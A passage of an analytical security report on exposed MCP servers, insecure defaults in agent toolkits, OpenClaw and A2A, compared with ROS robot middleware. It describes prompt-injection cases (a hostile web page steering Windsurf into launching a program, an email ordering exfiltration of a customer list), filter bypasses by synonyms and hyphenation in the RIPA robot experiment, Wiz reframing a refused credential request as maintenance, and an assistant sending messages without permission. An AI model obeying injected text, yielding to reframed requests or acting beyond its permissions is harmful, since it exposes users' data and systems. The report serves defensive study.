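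- The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) describes an analysis by OX Security of 15,465 listed servers, some of which had expired domain names.

An expired domain name puts users at risk because anyone can buy it, and an agent with the old address in its settings would then send its requests to the new owner.

If servers really come and go this fast, one-day counts understate exposure, as they did with ROS masters. Flaws also become harder to report, since a server may vanish before anyone reads the message, and the same code may reappear at another address. The servers that Padilla rated most dangerous disappeared less often than the rest, with 9 of 41 gone in those three days. With so few servers, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the most dangerous servers are brief experiments.

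### Has the number of open servers grown?

Security companies have been publishing counts of live MCP servers since 2025. The first came from Trend Micro, which publishes this research as TrendAI. In July 2025, its *MCP Security* reported 492 servers with no client authentication. Its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* raised the number to 1,467. *May 2026* (Saleme, 2026) dates that update to 28 April 2026.

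Knostic, which sells protection against data leaks through AI tools, found 1,862 MCP servers in 2025. Its team checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without a login (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*). That result was close to inevitable, because the team had looked for servers that answer anonymous requests. Bitsight, which rates companies' security, found roughly 1,000 open servers, a result SiliconANGLE covered in December 2025. Bitsight's scanner tried three common paths on machines that showed signs of running MCP (Cruz, *It's 2 AM*).

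Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives a far larger number, 12,520 services on 28 April 2026. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a June 2026 search for servers built with one popular Python web server. The search found 2,305 open servers, or 2,045 after the team removed a suspicious group.

| Date | Source | Servers | What the number covers |
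|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | TrendAI | 492 | No client authentication |
| 2025 | Goldberg | 1,862 | Matched searches for MCP servers |
| December 2025 | Cruz | About 1,000 | Listed tools without authorization |
| April 2026 | TrendAI | 1,467 | Exposed, by the same team |
| April 2026 | Censys | 11,379 | Listed at least one tool |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 3,233 | No authentication |
| June 2026 | GuidePoint Security | 2,045 | Open, one type of web server only |

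Differences in method swamp any change over time in the table, since the two counts from April differ by a factor of almost eight. The number did not halve in late 2025, jump more than tenfold by April and then collapse, as the order of the rows suggests. The dates are also uncertain. The study by Zhou and colleagues appeared in May 2026, but two of its CVE numbers begin with 2025, so some of the work was evidently older.

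Censys took its count after only four days of scanning, and eight days later it had found more than 21,000 servers. Most of that rise must have come from the scanner covering more of the Internet. Duplicates also inflate the totals. GuidePoint Security removed one group of 260 entries named "news-extractor", nearly all on one company's network, but the Censys count includes 262 servers with that name.

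TrendAI's two counts of open servers are the only ones that can be compared with much confidence, because the same team produced both. They show a threefold rise in nine months, which very probably reflects real growth, although an improved scanner could account for part of it. Downloads of MCP's development kits suggest that its use also grew quickly, and nobody has shown that a larger share of servers is open.

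*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication in December. Comparing this figure with the earlier 40.55% can't show whether operators have become more careless, because the 8,774 servers came from a directory rather than an Internet scan.

Wiz and the five companies in the table all sell security products or data, so they benefit from alarming numbers. This seems to affect their wording more than their counts. TrendAI, for example, warned that over 90% of the 492 servers it studied gave direct read access to their data source. Most MCP servers are built to give that access, and the data may be harmless, such as a weather forecast.

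### Old protocol versions and old transports

Wiz attributes the missing logins to outdated software. Nearly all the exposed servers it found "still run the original version" of MCP, from November 2024, which had no rules for authorization. If Wiz were right, upgrades would gradually fix much of the problem.

Censys found almost the opposite three months earlier. In its data, 89.4% of servers reported the March 2025 version and only 8.3% the original.

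The handshake can explain both results. The client first proposes a version, and a server that supports it must reply with the same one. A modern server that still accepts the 2024 version will therefore report 2024 to a scanner that proposes it. Cruz prints the message in which Bitsight's scanner proposed the 2024 version, and a sample reply with the same date. If Wiz's scanner also proposed that version, its result mostly shows that servers remain compatible with old clients.

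Neither Wiz nor Censys states which version it proposed. Censys's scanner probably proposed the March 2025 version, because its article calls that version current, although two newer revisions were already out. If so, the 1,034 servers that answered with the 2024 version could not use the March 2025 one. About 8% is therefore a better estimate of the share of servers limited to the original version in April 2026, and "nearly all" is very likely wrong.

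A server's MCP version would be a weak explanation for missing authorization, because a web server can require an API key on any version and can omit authorization even on the latest one.

The evidence of slow upgrades is somewhat better for transports. In March 2025, MCP's maintainers replaced the original remote transport, SSE, with Streamable HTTP. More than a year later, TrendAI found that 1,227 of the 1,467 exposed servers it studied, or 84%, still used SSE. Clients were also slow to switch. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that SSE was the main transport for 194 of 341 clients. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), citing the same study, reports that only 95 supported Streamable HTTP in August 2025. As long as many clients need the old transport, an operator who drops it will lose users.

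However, 84% cannot be the share of open servers in general that used SSE. Only 240 servers in TrendAI's count did not use it, but less than two months later GuidePoint Security connected to 2,045 servers over Streamable HTTP, all of one type. TrendAI's scanner was probably better at recognizing SSE than Streamable HTTP. Many servers did keep using SSE long after it was replaced, but the true share is unknown.

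### What the open servers contain

A server without authentication matters only if a stranger can do something harmful with it. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of these servers (they do not say how many) and judged most to be tests or demonstrations. One serious exception belonged to a company's customer-management system. It was meant for internal use, but anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

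Wiz gives the only estimate of how many exposed servers lead to a sensitive system, about 10%. One server returned a named person's retirement balance to an anonymous caller, and another gave access to a company's internal list of security problems, which contained passwords. If 10% also held for the 7,973 servers counted by Zhou and colleagues and the 12,520 counted by Censys, roughly 800 and 1,250 servers, respectively, would lead to a sensitive system. These numbers are probably too high, because Wiz studied servers run by organizations, and a hobbyist's server is less likely to hold anything valuable.

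Tools that can run commands on the server's computer are the most dangerous. Censys put 687 services in a broad category for system control, but only about 90 had a tool with an explicit name such as `run_command`. Padilla also reports 687 tools of this kind, in a much smaller set of servers. The match may be a coincidence, but the two figures should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

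A few open servers control physical devices. GuidePoint Security found three home automation systems, in Spain, Poland and Romania, whose tools could reportedly operate lights, thermostats and smart locks.

Most of these judgments rest on the names and descriptions of tools, because calling a tool could change or reveal someone's data. Names can mislead, though. Censys found a server called `prod-corp-mcp-server` that offered database settings and API keys, and concluded that it was most likely a honeypot. Automated risk scores are not a reliable substitute. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, while Schipper's own scanner puts 63% in its lowest risk band.

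### Hosting platforms that require a login

Whether a server is open seems to depend heavily on where its developer hosts it. Of the 76 servers that Sohail reached, 56 ran on Smithery, a commercial platform that puts its own OAuth login in front of every MCP server it hosts. None of these 56 was open; 53 required a login and 3 failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login, 7 were open and 3 failed.

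Developers who care about security may prefer Smithery, so the platform may not fully explain the difference. The comparison group is also only 29 servers from the official registry. Sohail describes these as the registry's complete list of remote servers, which cannot be right if Kraishan found 370 there that had changed hosts. Even so, a gateway in front of every server makes it hard for a developer to forget to require a login.

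The gateway creates a problem that robot owners did not face. A company may want to inspect a server's tool descriptions before letting its agents connect, since a malicious description can contain instructions that mislead the model. Sohail could run this check on only the 7 open servers. For the 63 that required a login, a company would first have to get credentials from the server it was trying to vet.

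## Insecure defaults in MCP toolkits and agent frameworks

Most developers who use MCP install a toolkit rather than write the code that carries its messages. The toolkit's defaults then become part of their product, often by way of another package. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes one such case, which the company OX Security found while testing GPT Researcher, an open-source AI research program. Users could add an MCP server by typing a command into the program's settings, and the researchers discovered that the machine would run any command entered there. They first blamed a package that connects MCP to LangChain, a popular framework for AI applications, but it only passed the command to the official MCP toolkit, which ran it. The developers of each project could assume that another project had checked the command.

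Web frameworks spread their defaults in the same way. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) surveyed 11 robot and embodied-AI applications built with Gradio, FastAPI or Streamlit, which are tools for putting Python programs on the web. All 11 lacked authentication in some form. These were hobby and student projects, so they are weak evidence about commercial robots. But the omissions were probably not all deliberate, since applications built with these frameworks have no login unless the developer adds one.

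### How the stdio transport starts a server

Because an AI application starts its own stdio servers, its settings have to name a program to run. The official toolkits have one field for the program and another for its arguments, according to the security company Cantina. A typical entry names `python` and `myapp.py`. The toolkit starts the program and then tries to open an MCP connection with it. If the program is not an MCP server, the connection fails, but the program has already run.

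This is harmless if the person who writes the settings owns the computer, since they could start the same program from a terminal. The toolkit can't detect whether they do. Suppose a company puts an AI application on a public server and lets visitors add MCP servers through a web form. Any program a visitor enters then runs on the company's server with the application's permissions, unless the application first checks whether the visitor is allowed to choose a program.

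OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways products missed this check. Some had no login. Bisheng had one, but anyone could register. Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote MCP servers in their web forms, yet the software behind the forms still accepted requests to start local ones.

In the code editor Windsurf, an attacker could run a program without access to a form. Windsurf's AI model could edit the settings file, so a hostile web page that the model read could lead it to add an entry naming the program. Windsurf then started the program without asking the user.

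### The 17 products and the estimate of 200,000

OX published its findings in April 2026. The figures in its announcement and in the coverage measure very different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 17 | Products in OX's advisory, three of them unnamed |
| 12 | Products on that list with a CVE number |
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran commands |
| 7,374 | Public servers that OX counted through Shodan |
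| Up to 200,000 | OX's estimate of all vulnerable installations |
| Over 150 million | Downloads across the software supply chain |

The first three are the best supported. The advisory describes the flaw in each product and lists five related flaws that other researchers had reported separately. It is a better source for the count than OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which gives the same CVE number to two products.

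The exact figure of 7,374 appears in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security software for agents. He calls these servers confirmed as vulnerable, but OX's announcement describes them only as "publicly accessible". A stdio server has no network address, so a search engine can find only the application that might start one. Whether a stranger could reach that application's settings depends on the product and how its owner configured it. OX reports running commands on six live services, so it probably never tested most of the 7,374.

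The estimate of 200,000 is about 27 times larger. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX extrapolated it from a ratio, but OX's announcement doesn't show the calculation. There may well be that many installations on private networks and laptops, but that wouldn't mean a stranger could take over 200,000 machines. Download counts are an even worse estimate of the number of victims.

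### Anthropic's case for leaving stdio alone

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. By OX's account, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol and said that developers were responsible for checking inputs. flyingpenguin quotes a longer reply in which Anthropic wrote that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Both replies are second-hand, and VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had issued no public statement and had not answered VentureBeat's questions.

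ITPro quotes another reply that rejected the report because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. This appears to concern coding assistants, where a person sees a proposed edit and accepts or refuses it. The reasoning does not apply to the web forms, since the person filling in the form may be the attacker.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) security policy, a malicious local server can already run code because somebody has started it, and the toolkit's stdio transport "is not a sandbox". The project's *Security Best Practices* calls stdio "not inherently vulnerable" and makes the client responsible for safety. A client that installs local servers with one click must show the user the full command, warn that it will run code, and wait for approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring consent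 in July 2025, six months before OX got in touch, so the project already knew that untrusted settings were dangerous.

There is a good argument for this division of labour. Most programming languages have a function that starts other programs, and people rarely blame the language when a web developer passes untrusted input to that function. Stdio is meant to start local programs, including ones the user has just written, so a toolkit that refused unfamiliar programs would be much less useful to the people it was built for.

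The description "secure default" is harder to accept. A developer can tell what a function called "run command" does, but `StdioServerParameters`, the name in the Python toolkit, looks like a group of connection settings. Many separate teams made the same mistake with it, and the packages in between did not catch it. flyingpenguin reports that LangChain told OX the application's author was responsible, while FastMCP, another toolkit, said it was following the MCP specification. This left responsibility with the application developers, who were the least likely to know how the toolkit worked internally.

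### OX's four proposals

flyingpenguin lists the changes OX asked for:

1. The toolkit would start only servers described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance.
2. It would block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers would have to set a "dangerous mode" flag before starting a program from text that can vary.
4. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

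OX's own tests are evidence against relying on the second proposal. Flowise and Upsonic already limited users to a list of approved programs, but OX got past both lists because some approved programs can start others, and neither product checked their arguments well enough to prevent this. Two of those programs, `npm` and `npx`, are also common ways to install and start MCP servers, so a toolkit that blocked them would break many legitimate set-ups.

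OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives the flag as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`. The toolkit can't determine whether the developer or a visitor wrote the text it receives, so it would probably have to require the flag for every launch, including harmless ones. Tutorials would then put the flag in their first example, and developers would copy it without thinking, much as ROS users would copy a command that turns security off. Reviewers could still search for the flag.

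The manifest looks most useful for web applications, where visitors could pick from servers the operator had approved but could not enter a new command. On a laptop, it would add a step for every new server. It would also fail wherever an attacker can change the manifest, and an AI model with permission to edit settings files might be able to do that.

Signed listings address a different danger, malicious servers in marketplaces. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. A signature would make the publisher easier to trace, but it would not show that the code was safe, and it would not reduce the risk from web forms.

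A change to the toolkits would protect a downstream project only once that project upgraded, and projects that rely on free-text commands would have to be rewritten first. OX's claim that one change would protect every project instantly is therefore too optimistic. Each of the 17 products also had a flaw of its own, but OX is right that the toolkits could have made the mistake harder to make. For example, they could leave stdio on laptops as it is and offer applications with outside users a separate function that accepts only a fixed list of servers.

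By 1 May, the only upstream change was to the documentation. VentureBeat reports that nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic added a note to its security policy that developers should use stdio adapters with caution. Downstream, LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng had released fixes, and Upsonic had added a warning. According to the Model Context Protocol page on MCP's security group, the group's work now covers process isolation for stdio and shared security defaults for the toolkits, but these are still under discussion.

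All 12 CVEs in OX's list belong to downstream products. In the incentive model, this keeps the maintainers' share of the loss low, because it is the products' reputations that suffer, even when the risky code came from upstream.

### Servers that listen on every network interface

An MCP server that uses HTTP has to listen on a network address. If it listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect to it. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections from every network the machine has joined. A developer who tests the server from a browser on the same machine won't notice the difference, but on a café's wireless network, other customers may be able to connect to a server that listens on 0.0.0.0.

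The official Python toolkit made servers available on 0.0.0.0, according to Durner's undated *Security Vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*, which summarizes work by two researchers named Jaisal and Jorian. They scanned only part of the Internet and found 104 exposed servers, some of which gave access to databases and internal tools. Durner does not say which versions of the toolkit used 0.0.0.0 or whether the maintainers have since changed it.

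CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from an industry coalition, treats network binding and missing authentication as separate classes of threat. The distinction is useful because the same server without a login may be tolerable when bound to loopback but dangerous when bound to 0.0.0.0.

Defaults that limit a server to local access also tend to be changed once people need to share it. *InferD* (2026) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama listens on loopback by default, but its documented set-up for several users makes it listen on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0). The dashboard of Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, has no authentication by design and relies on a firewall. *InferD* also cites a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found missing authentication to be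 widespread.

### Protection against hostile web pages

Code from the Internet can still reach a server on loopback, because the user's browser runs on the same machine and executes code from each page the user visits. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's data, and they tell sites apart mainly by domain name. In a DNS rebinding attack, a hostile site makes its own domain name point to the visitor's computer, so the browser treats the local server as part of the hostile site. The server can block this attack by rejecting requests for any host name it isn't configured to accept.

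The Python toolkit left this protection off by default until version 1.23.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*. The fuller description in *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the problem affected only local HTTP servers that had no authentication and whose developers had not configured the protection themselves. A malicious web page could use such a server's tools on the user's behalf. Servers that use stdio were not affected.

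MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Python SDK* (2025) classifies the flaw as "Insecure Default Initialization of Resource". The toolkit's insecure default received its own CVE number, and the maintainers changed it. This was probably much easier than changing stdio would be, because hardly anyone needs an unfamiliar website to reach a server on their laptop, whereas stdio is meant to start a program the user chooses.

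The older default very likely remains in use, since version 1.23.0 protects only servers whose owners have upgraded to it. An Internet scan can't count the remaining servers because it can't reach those that listen on loopback. Many public servers still used the old SSE transport a year after it was replaced, which suggests that owners are slow to upgrade.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is the MCP project's own debugging tool. A developer uses it through a web page, and a small proxy program on the same computer starts MCP servers over stdio. Versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, so a malicious page in another browser tab could send requests to the proxy. Durner notes that this could let an attacker run code on the machine.

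The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, is one of the five related findings in OX's advisory. It is also one of the better arguments for OX's side, because it dates from the year before the dispute. The project's own tool had let outsiders choose which program to start, the mistake Anthropic later expected every application developer to avoid.

The Model Context Protocol guidance now warns specifically about this design. It describes stdio as safe when a client uses it directly, but with a proxy that can start programs, a flaw in a web page may give an attacker control of the whole computer. The proxy's token does not fully solve the problem, since hostile code inside the genuine page could steal it. The guidance recommends running the started programs in a sandbox and asking for further authorization before dangerous commands.

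### Langflow

Langflow, which OX Security says is owned by IBM, is an open-source tool for building AI workflows. OX found that it gave a session token to anyone who opened its page, so a person working alone didn't have to log in. Its settings also accepted stdio servers. Both defaults are convenient on a laptop, but together they let any visitor run programs when Langflow was on a public machine.

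OX found 915 Langflow installations on Shodan, although the developers had designed the tool for local use. Some owners may have required a login, either in Langflow itself or in front of it, so fewer of the 915 may have been open.

OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 but did not receive a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. On 1 May, VentureBeat still listed the fix as partial, with the token freely available, and advised owners to block the automatic login and isolate the software from the rest of the machine. OX's advisory lists every version as affected. Neither source gives a later count of exposed installations.

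Langflow could keep its automatic login for people who run it on one machine and refuse to start on a wider network until the owner sets a password. OpenClaw now does something very similar.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that can act through a user's email, calendar and smart-home devices. Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot, and it was briefly called Moltbot. Its central program, the gateway, passes requests between the user, the AI model and the tools. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the gateway listened only on the local machine by default and that the documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Even so, the number of instances Censys could see grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January 2026.

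Many owners evidently wanted to reach their assistant from elsewhere. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 17,470 instances, 98.6% of them with cloud or hosting companies, and concluded that most were intentional server installations. These owners had to change a local-only default to get the access they wanted. Whether the gateway still checked callers after that change mattered more than the default itself. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach still required a token.

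The gateway was vulnerable because it exempted local connections from strict authentication, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026). Server owners often use a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the Internet and forwards them to another program on the same machine. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities* explains that every forwarded request came from the local machine, so the gateway let every visitor in without authentication. It did not check whether a local connection was carrying somebody else's request. A bridge from ROS 1 to ROS 2 creates a similar problem.

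The developers added a setting where the owner lists trusted proxies. However, GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) records the same missing check in a part of OpenClaw that received messages from BlueBubbles, a messaging service. The flaw let callers bypass a password the owner had set.

### Did OpenClaw's exposure fall?

CyberDesserts (2026) reported in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that the number of exposed OpenClaw instances fell by about 53% in six weeks as owners reacted to warnings. It compared counts from two different companies, SecurityScorecard's 135,000 in February and Censys's 63,070 on 31 March.

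| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 2 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

The two Censys counts show almost a threefold rise, but they aren't strictly comparable because the January search matched web page titles and the March search used a software label. Exposure could have peaked in February and then fallen, but these numbers don't show that it fell by half. *ASTELD* (2026) adds to the uncertainty by citing reports of more than 500,000 instances in late March, about eight times the Censys figure. More than 15,000 of those instances were reportedly open to takeover through known flaws.

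OpenClaw's developers made the defaults stricter. Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, strengthened the security warnings during set-up, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). At the end of March, a test version began to require the configured token in one case where the gateway had automatically trusted local callers, according to that version's notes.

OpenClaw's *Network exposure* documentation, as of October, describes a much more closed system. The gateway requires authentication by default, and the set-up process creates a token even for local use. If the owner opens the gateway to a wider network without configuring authentication, it will not start. It also rejects forwarded requests from proxies the owner has not listed.

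With these changes, OpenClaw creates a token automatically, like Jupyter, and does not run openly, like Mosquitto. In a container, it listens on every interface so that other containers can reach it, but unlike the official Redis image, it keeps its protection on. Several settings that weaken protection have names beginning with "dangerously", and a built-in audit command reports known insecure settings, so an owner or inspector can find them easily.

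OpenClaw's developers had strong reasons to adopt a stricter default. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, more than five times as many as there were records in the disputed ROS batch. The project was also young, so a stricter default would break fewer existing installations. It is hard to say which reason mattered more.

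No published count shows what share of exposed gateways allowed access without authentication before and after the changes. That share would measure the effect of the changes better than the totals do, because a gateway whose owner adds a token but leaves it on the Internet is safer, yet every total still includes it.

A login also leaves open what a caller may do. OpenClaw's shared token makes access to its web API "effectively all-or-nothing", so anyone who obtains the token gets full control. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) attributes 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified in OpenClaw to access failures, a category that includes both permissive defaults and agents that exceed their permissions. One user complained that the assistant had started sending messages through Discord and Instagram without permission. Authentication at the gateway would not have prevented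 that, because the user had set up the assistant.

### What Agent2Agent requires

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025, lets AI agents from different companies give each other tasks over the web. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its abilities and can state how callers must authenticate. The 2025 versions of the specification made the authentication entry optional. A server had to enforce whatever authentication its card declared, so a server whose card declared none could accept every caller and still comply with the specification.

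A2A therefore leaves operators roughly the same choice as MCP does over HTTP. This is harder to justify for A2A, because it has no equivalent of stdio and its agents are normally meant to be called from outside. Outsiders can check whether an agent's card lists a login requirement, though a missing entry is as ambiguous as an open MCP server.

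## Where agent tool protocols differ from robot middleware and where they meet

MCP's maintainers published their first authorization rules 141 days after the protocol's first revision. ROS users waited almost nine years after the first public code for the announcement of SROS. The shorter gap favours MCP, because there were probably still few remote servers to retrofit in March 2025.

The early start has helped less than it might have. In a study published more than a year later, Zhou and colleagues found that about 40% of live remote servers still had no authentication. MCP has also spread quickly, so its maintainers have little time to introduce a stricter default before doing so would break many systems.

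### Hosted servers and robot firmware

A company that hosts its own MCP server can add a login in a day, and every user will have to log in the next time they connect. But a robot manufacturer has to test new firmware and then get it installed on robots at its customers' sites. Some of the recorded flaws in MiR's robots went unfixed for more than a year.

Quick updates help only if operators have a reason to make them, and the large AI applications give them little reason to. According to Anthropic's documentation, its assistant Claude supports three 2025 versions of the authorization rules and the outdated SSE transport. Operators who don't update therefore keep their Claude users. Stdio servers run on users' own computers, so, as with robots, someone has to update them one machine at a time.

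A hosted server can also change after a company approves it. A tool for searching notes could pass review on Monday and have a new description on Tuesday with instructions for the model to send the notes elsewhere. Zuplo, a software vendor, reports that ChatGPT freezes a tool's description at approval and applies later changes only when an administrator publishes them. This is a sensible protection, but the code behind the tool can still change without any change to the description.

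### Could the large AI applications refuse open servers?

Claude and ChatGPT can both connect to remote servers that don't require a login. Anthropic's developer documentation lists "No authentication" as one of three ways for Claude to connect, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* lists the same option. If both products refused such connections, many commercial operators would have to add a login.

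Anthropic doesn't require the servers in its directory to have a login either. The directory's policy requires OAuth only for remote servers that "require authentication", so developers decide whether their servers need a login. A server that gave customer records to anyone might still break the policy's privacy rules, but users can bypass the directory and add a server to Claude by its address.

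Anthropic could probably enforce a stricter rule without much technical difficulty. All the Claude applications share one authentication system, which already has requirements that are not in the MCP specification. For example, Claude abandons a first sign-in if the authorization server takes more than ten seconds to respond.

A refusal could cut off legitimate public servers, such as product catalogues. To avoid this, a narrower rule could block only tools that change data on servers that never requested a credential. Both applications already read labels that mark tools as read-only, and ChatGPT treats an unlabelled tool as one that can write. However, the server's developer supplies the labels, so a dishonest developer could mark a deletion tool as read-only.

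Even a strict refusal would influence only operators who want Claude or ChatGPT users. Strangers could still use their own clients to call every other open server.

Microsoft has come closest to a client that refuses servers that fail security requirements. Its *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a Windows registry that AI applications use to find MCP servers. By default, the registry offers only servers that come in a signed package, declare what they need and can run in a contained environment. According to its *Ignite 2025 furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers* (2025), a proxy verifies the client, enforces permissions and logs each call.

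Developer mode lets servers run without meeting all the registry's requirements, as does a Windows setting that reduces the protections. Researchers at Origin also noted that MCP servers did not have to register with Windows at all. Microsoft still labels some of the material in its documentation as pre-release. It also warns that permission to read a user's files applies to the whole AI application, so every MCP server the application uses gets the same access.

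The registry mostly protects users from untrustworthy servers running on their own computers. It does not force companies to require a login on their remote servers.

MCP use is concentrated in large AI applications, which gives them the power to set conditions, but the largest have not used it to require logins. Robotics seems to have had no equivalent. A robot's owner usually runs both the robot and the programs that command it, so no outside application had enough robots depending on it to do the same. The ROS 2 maintainers could have made the default secure themselves, but they left it open.

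### Finding and using an open server

According to Wiz, an open MCP server is easier to attack than an ordinary web service partly because it lists its tools and the inputs each one expects. One generic client can also call any server, since they all use the same handshake.

A ROS 1 master lists its topics, much as an MCP server lists its tools, and anyone can download the software to connect. But the ROS list doesn't describe what each topic does, and the researchers who tested Herb2 had to ask its laboratory for a missing message format. An MCP server supplies the format with its list, so an unfamiliar MCP server takes less skill to attack than an unfamiliar robot.

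Wiz adds that some servers offer a language-model agent with command-line access as a single tool, so an intruder only has to describe what they want done. One agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but returned them when Wiz described the same action as routine maintenance. The operator may not notice such a call, because the server contacts the systems behind it with its usual credentials and no failed login triggers an alarm.

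By mid-2026, someone was scanning for MCP servers. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with a few low-traffic sites and no MCP server. The host received correctly formed MCP opening messages from 49 addresses, more than for any other category of scanning in the data. Other requests were for files where AI coding tools keep server addresses and credentials. Some of these requests checked only whether the file existed, which saves time when scanning a very large number of hosts.

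Santander Pelaez concluded that this was a broad scan, not one researcher's project. The 49 addresses could still belong to a handful of organizations, and some were probably harmless, since security companies and academics were counting MCP servers that year. The search for credential files is harder to explain as research. The host had no MCP server, so the logs can't show what the senders would have done if they had found one.

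One host is a small sample, but it recorded more targeted interest than the ROS 1 honeypots of 2023, which received no messages that a ROS master could parse. In the incentive model, this suggests that closing the default would prevent more compromises per public MCP server than per exposed robot, and so that the case for a closed default is stronger for MCP than it was for robots.

### Stored credentials and moving machines

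An MCP server often stores a key for another system and uses it for every caller. If the server requires no login, a stranger can use the key without seeing it. Wiz found a server connected to an identity-management system that offered tools to add, change and delete applications. Wiz did not call these tools, to avoid causing damage, so some might not have worked. On a few other servers, Wiz obtained temporary cloud credentials.

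Wiz found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those exposed at least one server. That is roughly 13% of all the environments, though some of these servers may have been public on purpose.

A robot can injure someone. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that a robot's movement can amplify a software failure before anyone corrects it, and that physical actions are typically irreversible. A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but it cannot undo an injury or recall customer records that someone has copied.

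MCP incidents will probably be more frequent than robot incidents but, on average, less severe. One person can try to connect to thousands of public MCP servers over the internet, while most robots are reachable only from a local network. A company with an open MCP server often exposes its own data, so it has a direct reason to require a login, whereas an open warehouse robot mainly endangers the people working near it. MCP operators may therefore act sooner than robot manufacturers did, at least where the data is their own.

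### Misleading text from an approved server

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize the day's customer emails. The company's MCP server checks the user's token and returns the emails. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the email as text in the same conversation, and it may follow the email's instruction.

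This is prompt injection. Authentication cannot prevent it, because the user and the server are both genuine and the stranger never has to connect to either. Narrow authorization can limit the damage. If the user's token permits reading emails but not sending them, the email server will reject a request to send the list, although the model might have another tool that can send it.

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, measured how often instructions added to object labels redirected a simulated ROS 2 robot. The robot passed the label text to a language model, which chose whether to drive to zone A or zone B. The normal label said to go to zone A. Dorzhiev added an order to go to zone B in three forms and tested each 100 times on five models. On average, the added order succeeded in 83.5% of runs.

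Two models never followed a plain order to ignore the earlier instruction, but always followed the added text when it imitated a system message or a prompt template. A filter blocked all three original wordings. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised versions, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts succeeded. All 58 came from two versions, one that replaced the filter's forbidden words with synonyms and one that put hyphens between the letters of the command.

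The 83.5% figure is a poor guide to how a current AI assistant would behave. Most of the models were small or old, and the label was the robot's instruction, so an attacker who could change it could just have written "Move to zone B". The experiment therefore tested which of two conflicting orders a model would follow. That setup is easier to exploit than one in which the model has a separate request from its user.

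In a second test, Dorzhiev published false distance readings on the robot's network, and one of the five models turned or stopped as intended in all 90 runs. DDS authentication would have kept an outsider from publishing those readings, but it would not have blocked the misleading label, because the robot's own camera and text-reading program would have had valid certificates. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes the same point about SROS2, which protects messages in transit but cannot verify that they match the robot's surroundings.

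AI companies check some of the text that reaches their models. Anthropic's directory rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or try to override Claude's own instructions. But reviewers can't check in advance the text that a tool will return later, such as a new email. Padilla notes that servers can also supply prompt templates that are inserted word for word into the model's input.

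Approval prompts offer some protection, but they depend on the application. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that MCP does not specify what approval should happen before a tool runs. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before write actions by default, though a user can let it remember the answer for the rest of a conversation.

The comparison with robots understates one risk of MCP. False camera images can make a conventional navigation program steer into a wall, but they cannot make it open a file or send an email. A language model with access to many tools might do either after reading a single sentence. Requiring a login on every server would therefore solve less of the problem for AI agents than for conventional robots.

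### MCP servers that command ROS robots

Several open-source projects now let language models control robots through MCP. The main one is probably *ROS MCP Server*, which began in April 2025, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. It supports ROS 1, ROS 2 and many AI applications, including Claude and ChatGPT. In one demonstration, Claude worked out the message formats of a production industrial robot, read the technicians' manuals, tested the gripper and reported the cause of a fault.

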